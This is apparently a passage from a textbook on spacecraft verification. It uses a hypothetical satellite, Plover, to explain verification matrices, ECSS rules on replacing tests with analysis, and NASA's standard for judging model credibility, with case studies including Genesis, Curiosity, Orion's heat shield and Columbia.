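Managers like to reduce a matrix to a percentage. Suppose that Plover's full specification has 400 requirements, and that the team has closed 380 of them, or 95%. Sorted by main method, they might look like this:

| Main method | Requirements | Closed | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 110 | 110 | 100% |
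| Review of design | 130 | 130 | 100% |
| Analysis | 90 | 84 | 93% |
| Test | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| All | 400 | 380 | 95% |

The easy rows close first. The team can check drawings before there is any hardware, and can read a label in seconds. The rows still open tend to be those that need the complete satellite, depend on several other results, or have already failed once. So the 20 open rows are far from a random sample of the 400. If each had a 5% chance of revealing a problem, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one problem would be

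$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

The percentage of requirements closed is also a poor guide to the time remaining. If the 14 open tests each need four days in the same vacuum chamber and cannot share a run, they will take 56 days, no matter how many inspections are already complete.

The percentage of rows closed also depends on how the requirements are divided. Suppose Plover has 85 connectors and the team has closed 200 of the matrix's 400 rows, including PLV-4, which covers all the connector labels. Splitting PLV-4 into 85 rows, one per connector, would raise the percentage from 50% to 59% without any more verification.

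ECSS requires every issue of the control document to summarise its close-out status. The blank summary table in the ECSS handbook is more informative than a single percentage because it breaks the work down by method, stage and level of assembly. But the table counts planned and executed checks, and a check can be executed without closing its requirement, as with the cold run that took 66 seconds.

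A customer who receives a closure count should therefore also ask for a list of the open rows, what each still needs before it can close, and how a failure would affect the schedule. Rows closed by waiver should be counted separately. The customer should also check how the count has changed over time. It should fall after a repair like the one to Plover's power unit, and if it doesn't, the team may have neglected to reopen the affected rows.

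### How tracking goes wrong

Even a carefully maintained matrix can contain wrongly closed rows, often because the evidence doesn't match the requirement's wording. PLV-2 allows 60 seconds from the command. Suppose the technicians had started the clock when the first panel moved, and the release mechanism had taken nine seconds to let go in the cold. The slowest run, recorded as 52 seconds, would really have taken 61, and the array would have failed the requirement. The test report would have been accurate, and someone skimming it for a number below 60 would have closed the row.

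ECSS requires a test report to list its requirements and compare the results with them, but this helps only if someone reads the full text of each requirement. The best time to catch the mistake is before the test, when the engineer who wrote the requirement can check the procedure. That engineer knows why the clock should start at the command, and the technicians may never have been told.

Evidence from lower levels can also be hard to trace. PLV-8 sets a radiation dose that each electronic unit must withstand, so Plover's team closes it with reports from several suppliers. Suppose the reports for 13 of the 14 units give the dose and the production batch, but the fourteenth is only a letter stating that the unit "meets specification". If the board accepts the letter, nobody can later tell from the record what dose the unit received or whether the supplier tested it.

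When lower-level evidence fully verifies a requirement, ECSS requires the supplier to identify the path to that evidence. The supplier must also close qualification and acceptance at the lower level first. *Requirements Development*, a list of assurance checks from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government on space programmes, includes a check that the verification record accounts for requirements satisfied at lower levels.

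A flight of the complete system can also leave gaps in the evidence. Artemis I, the first flight of the Space Launch System, carried an Orion capsule without a crew. There were problems with the imagery, NASA failed to recover some of the hardware that the capsule had jettisoned, and some telemetry was inaccessible. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) found that these gaps had affected NASA's ability to fully evaluate and address certain launch, landing and recovery risks. In a matrix, such a check would count as executed, but there would be little evidence for closing the row.

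Schedule pressure makes both problems worse. As a review approaches, a board with 20 open rows and a customer who expects none may be tempted to close some of them subject to a final report. This is easy to do because the handbook allows the first issue of a test report to contain only raw results and a preliminary assessment, with the complete engineering evaluation following in the final issue. A board that closes a row on the first issue has not yet seen the evaluation that might reveal a timing error like the one above. It would be better to leave the row open and write "final report due 12 March" in the reason column.

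The matrix also depends on how well a company handles its defects. SpaceNews reported in August 2024 that the audit of Block 1B had found serious quality control lapses in Boeing's work. Officials at the Defense Contract Management Agency, which monitored the work for NASA, told the auditors that Boeing's process for addressing contractual noncompliance had been ineffective and that the company had generally been unresponsive about taking corrective action.

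These findings concern how Boeing built the rocket's stages, and don't show that anyone closed a requirement improperly. But a Verification Control Board relies on the same process, because it sees only the nonconformances that people report. If Plover's technicians had rerouted the cable without reporting it, the board could have closed PLV-2 based on a test made with the cable in a different place.

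## Deciding when analysis may replace a test

Some rows in Plover's matrix will never contain a test report. PLV-7, the re-entry requirement, is verified entirely by calculation, and many others are verified by approved drawings. Nobody objects to this when a test is impossible. The decision is harder when a team could run a test but would rather not, because the vacuum chamber has no free weeks or an older product has already passed the same test. ECSS has rules for these decisions, and it loosened some of them in 2018.

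### The risk assessment

ECSS requires a risk assessment for every requirement that a project verifies only by analysis or review of design. The assessment determines whether the requirement's impact on the mission is major or minor. If it is major, the supplier must also plan how to reduce the risk. The assessment and any such plan go into the verification plan, which the customer approves before the work begins. The customer therefore learns which requirements will go untested while it can still insist on a test.

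Under the rule, the project decides what counts as major. Suppose Plover stays in orbit for seven years after its mission instead of five. The extra two years would not affect its pictures, so an engineer who reads "impact on the mission" literally could call PLV-7 minor. But the five-year limit comes from the operating licence, and Plover cannot fly its mission without one. The fire service and its supplier should agree on what "major" means before they assess the first requirement.

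The rule requires a risk assessment only for requirements verified by analysis alone. PLV-3, the pointing requirement, is exempt because its row also lists a test. Yet its largest error comes from the structure bending in sunlight, which the room-temperature air-bearing test doesn't show. A supplier could avoid the assessment for almost any requirement by adding a cheap test that measures something unimportant. The customer would do better to ask for an assessment wherever the number that decides compliance comes from a calculation.

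### What ECSS dropped in 2018

ECSS said more in the 2009 edition of its verification standard about what a project had to test and how it had to check its analyses. The two editions compare as follows.

| Subject | 2009 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical functions | Test all of them | No rule |
| Software | Include testing on the target hardware | No rule; the scope refers software to two other ECSS standards |
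| Requirements verified only by analysis or review of design | Assess the risk | Assess the risk |
| Where the impact is major | Plan to reduce the risk, including a cross-check by two independent analyses | Plan to reduce the risk, by means the project chooses |

A draft from February 2017, ECSS (2017), had already removed the two rules on testing but still required two independent analyses. That requirement disappeared during the following year, before the final text came out. The change log lists the clauses that changed but not the reasons.

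The rule on safety-critical functions still appears in the ECSS safety standard, which was revised less than two weeks after that draft. The standard requires suppliers to verify these functions by testing (ECSS, 2017). The tests must include the operating procedures, the people who carry them out, and the features meant to keep the functions working after a failure. Suppliers must also qualify the functions' safety-critical characteristics by test, with margins measured against the worst combination of environment and operating conditions.

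A function is safety-critical under this standard if losing it, degrading it or operating it wrongly could have catastrophic or critical hazardous consequences. The team has to make this judgment before considering any safeguards, so a supplier can't exempt a function by pointing to its backup. On Plover, the release mechanism for the solar array might qualify, because it could injure a technician if it fired on the ground.

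ECSS allows a supplier to omit a full-scale test if it justifies an equivalent method, based on representative hardware or models, and obtains approval for it. When a hazard is catastrophic and a team tests a flight function with non-flight equipment in place of some of the flight equipment, a third party that had no part in designing or qualifying the flight model must do the verification.

Deleting the line from the verification standard therefore looks more like removing a duplicate than changing policy. But a customer whose contract invokes only the verification standard no longer gets the rule. The fire service could get it by also invoking the safety standard, instead of writing its own clause.

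The independent analyses are a more serious loss, although they never gave as much protection as the phrase suggests. Suppose each of two analyses has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are completely independent, the chance that both are wrong is 1%. Now suppose that both rely on the same input, such as a forecast of solar activity, and that this input has a 4% chance of being wrong. Call the shared chance *s* and the chance of an error in one analysis alone *q*. Then

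$$s + (1-s)q = 0.10, \qquad P(\text{both wrong}) = s + (1-s)q^2.$$

With *s* = 0.04, *q* is about 0.063 and the chance that both are wrong is about 4.4%. The second analysis roughly halves the risk instead of cutting it to a tenth. Worse, two analyses that share a bad input will tend to give the same wrong answer, which makes that answer look confirmed.

The 2009 rule required independent models and suppliers but did not mention input data. If the fire service wants a cross-check on PLV-7, it should ask the second team to choose its own solar activity forecast and to calculate the satellite's area itself from the drawings.

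### When an earlier product can stand in for a test

Similarity is the form of analysis most likely to tempt a late project, because the evidence already exists and has already been paid for. ECSS limits its use according to the four categories of product history, which also determine how much qualification a product needs.

| Category | Product | Can similarity qualify it? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Unmodified, from the same maker and processes, already tested at least as severely as the new project requires | Yes |
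| B | Unmodified, but with a milder or different test history | Only if the differences call for no further testing |
| C | Modified | No |
| D | New design | No |

A new supplier, a substitute material or a different tool on the production line is enough to put an item in category C, as is a change to the drawings. A reaction wheel can match the old one in every dimension and still fall into category C because the company moved bearing assembly to another factory.

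The older product must also have qualified by some means other than similarity. Otherwise, small differences could accumulate. A supplier might test a pump at 60 °C, argue that a copy will survive 65 °C, and then offer a later copy for 70 °C on the grounds that the customer accepted the one for 65 °C, even though nobody had run any of these pumps above 60 °C.

Suppose the maker of Plover's solar array wants to skip the cold unfolding tests because it supplied the same array for an earlier satellite. If it tested the earlier array only down to −40 °C and Plover's must work at −70 °C, Plover's array is in category B and needs a test at the lower temperature. Once the technicians reroute the cable that dragged on the hinge, the array is in category C and the maker can no longer argue from similarity.

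ECSS's 2010 handbook describes similarity as an exceptional process that projects should not treat as a standard method. For safety-critical functions, the safety standard requires the customer's approval each time similarity is used. It also calls for a copy of the earlier verification, or a unique reference to it, along with the procedure and the requirement that applied at the time. A reviewer can then check what the earlier test measured, which may be less than people remember.

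The verification chapter of NASA's handbook has no equivalent categories, but it lists the degree of heritage among the factors to consider when planning verification. NASA uses the letters A to D for classes of payload risk, which help a project decide how formal its verification should be. A "class B" payload in an American document is therefore unrelated to a "category B" product in a European one.

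### Questions to answer before dropping a test

NASA's handbook justifies relying on analysis when nobody has built anything to test yet, which no longer applies once the hardware arrives. The ECSS handbook justifies it when ground conditions are unrealistic or when testing every case would be too costly, and these reasons can last for the whole project.

Taken together, the guidance suggests that an engineer should be able to answer these questions in writing before a test comes off the plan:

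1. Why can't the team run the test? "The hardware isn't ready" is a reason to postpone. "It would cost too much" may be a good reason, but then someone should write down the cost, so that the people accepting the risk can see what they are saving.
2. Is the function safety-critical? If so, and the safety standard applies, the supplier needs approval for an equivalent method.
3. Which faults would the test have found, and can the analysis find them? A thermal model can predict a hot corner. It can't reveal that a technician forgot to fit a heater.
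4. What happens to the mission if the analysis is wrong? This is the ECSS risk assessment, and it is worth doing even where another method in the row makes it optional.
5. Has anyone checked the model against measurements? The ECSS handbook asks for laboratory or flight data as far as possible, and for a stated range over which the results are valid. Judging whether a model is credible enough is a large subject of its own.
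6. Is the margin larger than the uncertainty? The handbook expects the analyst to allow for uncertainty and still show compliance with a defined margin.
7. What smaller test could run instead? When a test of the complete system is impractical or too expensive, the handbook recommends testing at a lower level and using analysis to cover the rest.
8. If the argument is heritage, what has changed since the earlier product, and did that product pass a test of this particular function?

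PLV-7 shows why the sixth question is useful. The analysis gave a worst case of 4.6 years against a limit of five, but that margin depends on the model of air density. The time a satellite takes to come down is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the air it passes through. If the air turns out 15% thinner than the model's worst case, Plover stays up for 4.6/0.85, or about 5.4 years, which breaks the limit. Before it signs, the customer should want to know how well the density model has matched real satellites.

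People seem most likely to skip the third question, because they usually run a test to check the requirement printed at the top of the procedure. Tests also reveal faults that nobody listed. The cold unfolding tests of Plover's array were meant to check a time limit, but they also revealed a stiff cable.

### Genesis: a test replaced by heritage

Genesis was a NASA spacecraft that collected solar wind particles and returned them to Earth in a capsule in September 2004. Switches inside the capsule should have sensed the deceleration of re-entry and started the sequence to open its parachutes, but they never opened, and the capsule hit the Utah desert at about 300 km/h. Scientists salvaged much of the sample from the wreckage.

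Investigators found that the designers had drawn the switches backwards, so the force of re-entry could not close them. The same error reversed the capsule's backup switches, which illustrates why the ECSS safety standard requires engineers to treat several failures with a common cause as a single failure.

The project had planned to spin the electronics in a centrifuge, which would have loaded the switches much as re-entry did. It dropped that test, partly on the grounds that the design came from Stardust, an earlier sample-return capsule by the same manufacturer.

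The heritage was weaker than it sounded. Engineers had repackaged the electronics for Genesis, and repackaging can change the direction a part faces. ECSS's categories did not govern the project, but they would have put the box in category C, which doesn't allow verification by similarity. Stardust also didn't land until January 2006, more than four years after Genesis launched. At that point the older design had passed its ground tests but had never opened a parachute at the end of a real mission.

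A centrifuge test could reveal the fault even if nobody suspected it, but other checks could easily have missed it. The switches would have opened and closed properly on a bench. An inspector comparing the box with its drawings would have found a match, because the error was in the drawings. A calculation might have caught the fault, but only if the analyst had worked out the direction of the force independently of the designer's drawing.

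### Curiosity: a landing nobody could rehearse

NASA's Mars Science Laboratory mission landed the Curiosity rover in August 2012. A heat shield and a parachute slowed the spacecraft, and then a rocket-powered stage lowered the 900 kg rover to the ground on cables. No one had landed anything this way before. The team could not rehearse the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is more than two and a half times as strong as on Mars and the surface air is roughly a hundred times as dense.

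The engineers divided the landing into parts they could test. They opened a full-size parachute in a wind tunnel and carried the landing radar over the desert on a helicopter and a jet aircraft. They also put samples of the heat shield material in arc jets, which blow extremely hot gas over them. The original material failed those tests, and the project replaced it. The engineers had calculated the conditions the heat shield would face, but it took a test to show that the material couldn't withstand them.

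A simulation then combined the parts. The team ran it thousands of times with different winds, air densities and hardware errors, and used the spread of results to predict where the rover might land. Curiosity landed about 2.4 km from its target, well inside the predicted area of roughly 20 by 7 km.

A single success is weak evidence that the method was sound, since a landing with a 30% chance of failure would also succeed seven times out of ten. A better reason to approve of Curiosity's use of simulation is that the test it replaced was physically impossible and the team measured many of the parts that went into the simulation. The engineers still had to trust the simulation for how those parts affected one another, which was probably the weakest point in their case. On Genesis, by contrast, the project could have run the test but relied on a comparison with an older product instead.

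### Orion's heat shield: the harsher test that misled

NASA built the Orion capsule to carry astronauts to the Moon and back. On its uncrewed Artemis I flight, which ended in December 2022, the outer material of the heat shield came off in pieces at more than 100 places instead of charring and wearing away gradually as intended. Ground tests before the flight had not led engineers to expect this.

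NASA gave its explanation two years later. Orion dips into the atmosphere, rises again and then makes its final descent. Between the two dips, the heating was milder than in the earlier ground tests, so the surface charred more slowly and stayed less porous. Gas kept forming underneath but could not escape, and its pressure cracked the material. In the ground tests, the stronger heating had produced a porous char that let the gas out.

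Here, more heat did not do more damage, which violates the assumption that lets spacecraft engineers test under harsher conditions instead of for longer. A team that had tested only at the highest heating rate would have calculated a comfortable margin but learned nothing about the condition that did the damage. Before relying on a severe test to cover milder conditions, engineers need a reason to believe that the failure they are concerned about gets steadily worse with severity.

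After the flight, NASA repeated its arc-jet tests at heating rates closer to the real ones and reproduced the cracking. The heat shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, was already attached to its capsule. NASA kept the shield and changed the return path so that Orion would spend less time in the conditions that had caused the cracking. An independent review team agreed with NASA's explanation of the cause.

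Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had worked on heat shields, disagreed publicly. He argued that NASA did not understand the failure well enough to predict how the shield would behave, and should not fly a crew with it. The dispute is about whether the analysis can predict cracking on a path that no capsule has flown, or only reproduce the cracking engineers have already seen.

NASA's case was much stronger than the one for the Genesis switches. A shield had been through a return from the Moon, laboratory tests had reproduced the fault, and measurements showed that the cabin had stayed at a comfortable temperature despite the damage. The case was weaker than the one for Curiosity in one respect, because earlier tests and analysis of this same shield had missed something important. No one could test a complete shield on the ground at the speed of a return from the Moon.

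A crew's safe return cannot settle such a dispute by itself, because the Artemis I capsule also came back in one piece. The recovered heat shield is better evidence because engineers can cut it up, measure how deep the char goes, find where the material cracked, and compare the results with predictions they wrote down before launch.

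## Judging whether a model or simulation is credible enough

Plover's team can only calculate when the satellite will re-enter, and it relies mostly on calculation for pointing, so somebody has to judge how far to trust the models. NASA's rules for making that judgement grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### Crater and the Columbia accident

About 80 seconds after Columbia's launch on 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the crew worked in orbit, engineers on the ground tried to calculate whether the wing could survive re-entry. The foam had broken the wing's leading edge, and during re-entry on 1 February hot gas entered the wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

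To assess strikes on the heat-resistant tiles under the wing, the engineers used an equation called Crater. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), engineers on the Apollo programme developed it in 1966 for impacts by micrometeoroids, and others adapted it to shuttle tiles between 1979 and 1985. It gives the depth *p* to which a projectile of length *L* and diameter *d* penetrates a tile:

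$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\,d\,\rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here ρ_P is the projectile's density, V is its speed at right angles to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. S_T and ρ_T are the tile's compressive strength and density. The constant 0.0195 comes from experiments, so the range of those experiments limits where the equation can be trusted.

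| Quantity | Range covered | Value for Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |
| Volume (cubic inches) | up to 3 | 1,200 |

The foam was 400 times larger than the largest test projectile. One of the engineers' early size estimates would have made it 640 times larger, according to Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, a reprint of part of the board's report. The first three rows still look reassuring. The ratio of length to diameter describes only shape, so a small chip and a large block can have the same ratio. For pieces with the same shape and speed, the equation makes depth proportional to diameter, so a 6-inch block should go three times as deep as a 2-inch one. Nobody had tested whether this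 held for larger pieces, because nobody believed that such large debris could hit the shuttle.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this result, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests. In its report to NASA, Boeing described the program as "designed to be conservative", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*. But those tests used small projectiles on single tiles, so the engineers had no more reason to discount the prediction for a large block than to believe it. They also pointed out that Crater ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile, but they had no test showing how well that layer would stop a block of that size.

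The leading edge, where the fatal damage occurred, was made of carbon panels instead of tiles. The engineers assessed these panels with a similar equation, calibrated in 1984 with ice cylinders less than an inch across. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of the scenarios they considered, the foam hit the leading edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they concluded that it would not penetrate. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this conclusion, but no one analyzed the panels further. The mission managers never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainties.

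### From the inquiry to a standard

The board found that NASA's tools for assessing debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate. In 2004, NASA reviewed what the board's findings meant for the whole agency, and one action from that review led to a standard on models. In September 2006, the Office of the Chief Engineer asked for a standard method of assessing the credibility of models and simulations. NASA issued an interim version of the standard that December and approved the first full edition in July 2008.

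NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), the current edition (NASA-STD-7009B), contains 43 requirements, up from 39 in the 2016 edition. They cover the process from the first statement of a model's purpose to the report on its results. The 2016 edition called for a single credibility assessment. The current one calls for an assessment of the model when its developers release it, and a separate assessment of the results each time someone uses it. This makes sense because a model's developers and users are often different people. The developers of Crater, for example, could not have known that someone would use it on a block of foam.

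### What the model is for, and how much depends on it

The developers begin by recording the model's intended use, including the decision it will inform and the range over which they expect to validate it. Plover's pointing requirement, PLV-3, depends on how far the structure bends when the Sun warms one side. The intended use of the bending model might read:

> Predict the angle between the star tracker and the camera when one side of the structure is up to 10 °C warmer than the other, to decide whether Plover meets PLV-3.

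The team then assesses criticality, which combines the consequence of a wrong decision with the model's influence on that decision. NASA suggests rating influence from 1, where there is ample flight or test information on the real system, to 5, where the model is the only source of information. The consequence scale runs from I (negligible) to V (catastrophic).

| Influence | I | II | III | IV | V |
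|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 3: moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red |
| 2: minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

A model in a red cell of the matrix is a clear candidate for the full standard. For a model in a yellow cell, managers decide whether to apply the standard together with the Technical Authority, the independent engineering line that also rules on waivers. There is no strong reason to apply the standard to a model in a green cell. Projects may adjust the scales and the matrix.

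If Plover's bending model is wrong, most of the satellite's images could be blurred and it would miss many of its success criteria, which is consequence IV. No one can observe the in-orbit bending before launch, so the model's influence is 4 or 5, and the cell is red either way.

The influence scale also suggests that gathering evidence that doesn't depend on the model reduces criticality. During Columbia's flight, engineers requested images of the wing in orbit three times, and managers dismissed every request. An image clear enough to show the damage would have made the calculations much less important.

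### Checking the model against its design and against the world

Verifying a model means showing that it correctly implements its design and equations. The developers check the code piece by piece and then as a whole. They also estimate numerical errors, such as those that come from dividing the structure into a finite number of blocks. Verification also covers typing mistakes, and one simple way to catch them is to write every input to a log file and compare it with what the user meant to enter.

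Validation compares the model with the real system, or with a close substitute. NASA wants the concept checked first. If the designers of the bending model had left out heat from the electronics, a reviewer might notice before anyone ran it. The team then compares the model's predictions with measurements. At a minimum, their uncertainty ranges must overlap. This test is weak if used alone, because a larger uncertainty makes it easier to pass. Suppose Plover's team measures a bending of 0.024 ± 0.002 degrees and the model predicts 0.020 ± 0.001. The ranges do not overlap, so the model fails. If the team decides that the prediction is really uncertain by 0.003, the ranges overlap and the same model passes. A project must record its own validation criteria, and it would do well to include a limit on the width of the uncertainty.

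The team should also keep the measurements it uses to adjust the model separate from those it uses to check it. NASA calls the adjustment calibration. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any five measurements, so agreement with a sixth that the team set aside is better evidence.

The domain of validation is the region enclosing all the sets of inputs for which the model agrees acceptably with the data used for comparison. It can be smaller than the range of each input suggests. If a chamber campaign tests strong lamps with the electronics off, then weak lamps with the electronics at full power, each input has covered its whole range. But nobody has tested strong sunlight and full power together, which is probably the hottest combination in orbit. Listing each input's minimum and maximum would put that combination inside the domain, although a plot of the two tested points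 would show it outside. With ten inputs, each either high or low, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and a chamber campaign might cover five.

NASA also asks for the model's domain of verification, where it solves its equations accurately enough, and its limits, beyond which it doesn't function correctly. A model can therefore produce numbers well outside its domain of validation, as Crater did for the foam.

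### Uncertainty, sensitivity and the report

Some uncertainty, which NASA calls aleatory, comes from real variation, such as small differences in how Plover faces the Sun on each orbit. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how well the glue between the structure's panels conducts heat. Measuring a sample of the glue would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

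An estimate of uncertainty can only include effects that somebody thought of. On Voyager, NASA's mission to the outer planets, the thrusters produced 21% less change in velocity than expected, and engineers suspected that the exhaust was hitting the spacecraft. Varying the inputs of a model that leaves out this effect would never reveal the shortfall. NASA recommends, but does not require, that teams record significant physical processes they left out of the uncertainty analysis.

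Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs most affect a model's results. For example, a textbook value for the glue's conductivity is good enough if doubling it barely changes the predicted bending, but the team should measure the conductivity if the bending changes by a third.

Finally, the team must give the decision maker its best estimate, the uncertainty, the assessments of the model and its results, any warnings, the risks of relying on the answer, and the qualifications of the people who built and ran the model. In the Columbia case, the engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used Crater only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to the foam. Under the present rules, the report would include his experience but might omit his reservations, because NASA only recommends including dissenting technical opinions.

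The rule on uncertainty is also weaker than it sounds, because a report with no estimate of uncertainty complies if it clearly states that none is available. That is still better than letting managers assume that a number is exact.

### Eleven factors, scored from 0 to 4

NASA divides the assessment into five factors for the model's capability and six for its results. Level 0 always means insufficient evidence. A model has to meet every condition of a level to earn it, with no partial credit. The levels for capability are, in shortened form:

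| Capability factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree (where the data used to build the model came from) | Some data traceable to informal records | Most data traceable to formal records, with uncertainties estimated | All data traceable to a representative source; important data good enough | All data traceable to the real system and good enough |
| Verification | Informal checks | Documented checks; most important errors acceptable | Rigorous checks of the whole model; all important errors acceptable | Reliable checks of the whole model; all errors acceptable |
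| Validation | Sound concept for a clear problem | Some important outputs match a representative system | All important outputs match the real system in a representative environment, across much of its range | All outputs match the real system in its operating environment, across its full range |
| Technical review | Informal, internal | Formal, internal | Independent | Independent, and reviewers reproduce the outcomes |
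| Process management | Informal process | Formal, approved process | Team measures its compliance | Team uses measurements to improve |

The results factors apply to each use of the model:

| Results factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use assessment | Right kind of model, but first use or very different from earlier ones | Within the model's limits; moderate differences from earlier uses | Within the domain of verification; minor differences | Within the domain of validation; nearly identical to earlier uses |
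| Input pedigree | As for data pedigree | As for data pedigree | As for data pedigree | As for data pedigree |
| Uncertainty | Sources identified, described in words | Most sources quantified; simplified calculation of their effect | All known sources carried through to most outputs | Statistical analysis of all outputs, by a validated method |
| Robustness (known sensitivities) | Estimated from similar problems | Known for a few inputs | Known for many inputs and some combinations | Known for most inputs and many combinations |
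| Technical review | Informal, internal | Formal, internal | Independent | Independent, and reviewers reproduce the outcomes |
| Process management | Informal process | Formal, approved process | Team measures its compliance | Team uses measurements to improve |

For robustness, NASA suggests that "few" means under 20% of the inputs, "many" means 20% to 50%, and "most" means more than half.

Level 3 of the use assessment requires only that the use fall within the domain of verification, where the equations are solved correctly. A team could therefore score 3 out of 4 on this factor while using a model under conditions where nobody has compared it with reality. Crater would have scored 1 at best for Columbia's foam strike, because that use was so different from earlier ones.

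### Scoring Plover's bending model

Suppose Plover's team puts the finished satellite in a vacuum chamber and warms one side with lamps. The two sides differ by 2 to 8 °C in different runs, and the structure bends by 0.003 degrees per °C of difference. In orbit, the satellite's white paint will darken with age and absorb more sunlight, so the model predicts a 10 °C difference and 0.030 degrees of bending by the end of the mission. The model's scores might look like this, next to the thresholds the project set before the work began.

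| Factor | Score | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data pedigree | 2 | 3 | Metal properties come from measured samples, but the glue's conductivity comes from a textbook |
| Verification | 3 | 3 | Rigorous checks of the whole model; every important numerical error is below 0.001 degrees |
| Validation | 3 | 3 | Flight satellite measured in the chamber; temperatures and bending both match |
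| Review of the model | 2 | 3 | The company's own engineers held a formal review |
| Management of development | 2 | 2 | Approved process; formal control of versions |
| Use assessment | 1 | 1 | First use of this model |
| Input pedigree | 3 | 3 | Data on ageing paint come from samples flown on other satellites |
| Uncertainty | 3 | 3 | 2,000 runs with all the known uncertainties; 95% give less than 0.036 degrees |
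| Robustness | 2 | 3 | Team varied 6 of 40 inputs separately, or 15% |
| Review of the results | 1 | 3 | A colleague read the report |
| Management of use | 2 | 2 | Approved process; formal control of versions |

A sceptical reviewer could give the model a 2 for validation. Level 3 requires the chamber runs to "significantly span" the range of operation, and they covered 6 of the 10 degrees expected in flight. NASA doesn't attach a number to "significantly span", so reviewers can disagree, which is one reason to have reviewers from outside the company.

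Because the 2,000 runs vary everything at once, they can give a good picture of the total uncertainty while leaving the robustness score low. The team won't know whether the glue matters until someone works out which inputs caused the spread. The gap in data pedigree from using the textbook value is serious if the glue matters and nearly harmless if it doesn't. NASA describes the factors as largely independent, but the importance of a gap in one can depend on another. The easiest next step for Plover is to vary the glue's conductivity in the model.

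### No pass mark and no total

NASA leaves each project to set and record its own thresholds for a model, taking the model's criticality into account. A model can miss a threshold and still support a decision, provided that the project reports the gap to the decision maker. This leaves room for judgement, but it also lets a project choose thresholds that it already knows it can meet. The fire service should agree on Plover's thresholds before the supplier builds the model.

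NASA also warns against combining the scores. The bending model's scores add up to 24, an average of 2.2. If the team had never compared the model with any measurement, its validation score would fall from 3 to 0. But if excellent management had also raised both process scores from 2 to 4, the total would rise to 25. Judged by the total, the better-managed but untested model would be more credible than the one that had matched the real satellite.

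The levels are also only a ranking, and the effort needed to move up one level varies. Moving from 0 to 1 on validation requires a sound concept and a clear statement of the problem, which might take a few weeks, while moving from 3 to 4 can require a space mission.

### Why the top validation score has to wait for flight

Level 4 validation requires measurements of the real system in its operating environment. Plover will operate in orbit, so its bending model cannot reach level 4 by direct measurement before launch. Reaching it after launch would take years, because the measurements must cover the full range of operation, including when the paint is five years old. Every output must also match the real system, including temperatures at places without sensors.

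NASA also allows a model to reach level 4 by matching a more detailed model that has already reached it. This helps when a team wants a fast, simple version of a model it already trusts. It doesn't help with a new satellite, because the detailed model would also need measurements from orbit, or to match a still more detailed model that had them.

Level 4 is easier to reach for a builder of satellites in series, because NASA allows the "real-world system" to be a whole class of systems. Data from the first ninety-nine satellites might therefore support level 4 for a model of the hundredth. Models of equipment that works only on the ground, such as the crane that lifts Plover, can also reach it before launch. But a simulation of a new method of landing on Mars, like Curiosity's, can't reach it before the first landing. Before a first flight, 3 is usually the highest sensible threshold for validation,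 because a project that insisted on 4 could not launch.

### The warning on results from outside the domain

NASA's requirement M&S 26 allows a team to use a model outside its permissible uses or its domains of verification and validation only if the team attaches a warning to the results. The warning must state the type of limit exceeded, how far the team exceeded it, and the likely consequences for the results. NASA's 2026 handbook, which also adds guidance on AI models, includes an example of this warning.

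Plover's analysis needs one, because the chamber runs stopped at 8 °C and the flight prediction is for 10 °C:

> WARNING: The model was used outside its domain of validation. The temperature difference was 10 °C, which is 2 °C (25%) above the highest validated value of 8 °C. Measured bending at 8 °C was 0.024 degrees, and PLV-3 fails if bending exceeds 0.042 degrees. To reach that limit, bending would have to increase three times as much per °C above 8 °C as it did in the tests. A joint slipping between 8 and 10 °C could have this effect, and no test covers it.

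The 0.042 degree figure combines the bending with the other three errors in the pointing budget. A customer can see from this warning that a slipping joint would matter but a modest error in the model would not. The warning also suggests a cheap test, which is to attach electric heaters to one side of the structure and warm it until the temperature difference reaches 12 °C.

A warning for Crater would have been much harder to write. The first two parts only require comparing a diameter of 6 inches with a limit of 2, and a volume of 1,200 cubic inches with a limit of 3. But the engineers had no tests from which to estimate the consequences, so the honest entry there would have been "unknown". That entry would have applied equally to the prediction of a deep hole and to the argument that Crater always exaggerated.

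A warning might not have saved the crew, since managers can disregard warnings. But with one, the Mission Management Team would have known that the calculation could not show whether the wing was safe, and the engineers would have had a stronger case for the images they were requesting.

### Adoption and weak points

NASA highly recommends the standard for critical decisions, but it is binding only where a programme, project or office directive specifies it. Like NPR 7123.1D, it applies to contractors only through their contracts. The 2016 edition applied on the same terms. NASA approved the first edition in 2008 for voluntary use. Existing programmes did not have to adopt it, and new ones were to adopt it according to their needs and how critical their analyses were.

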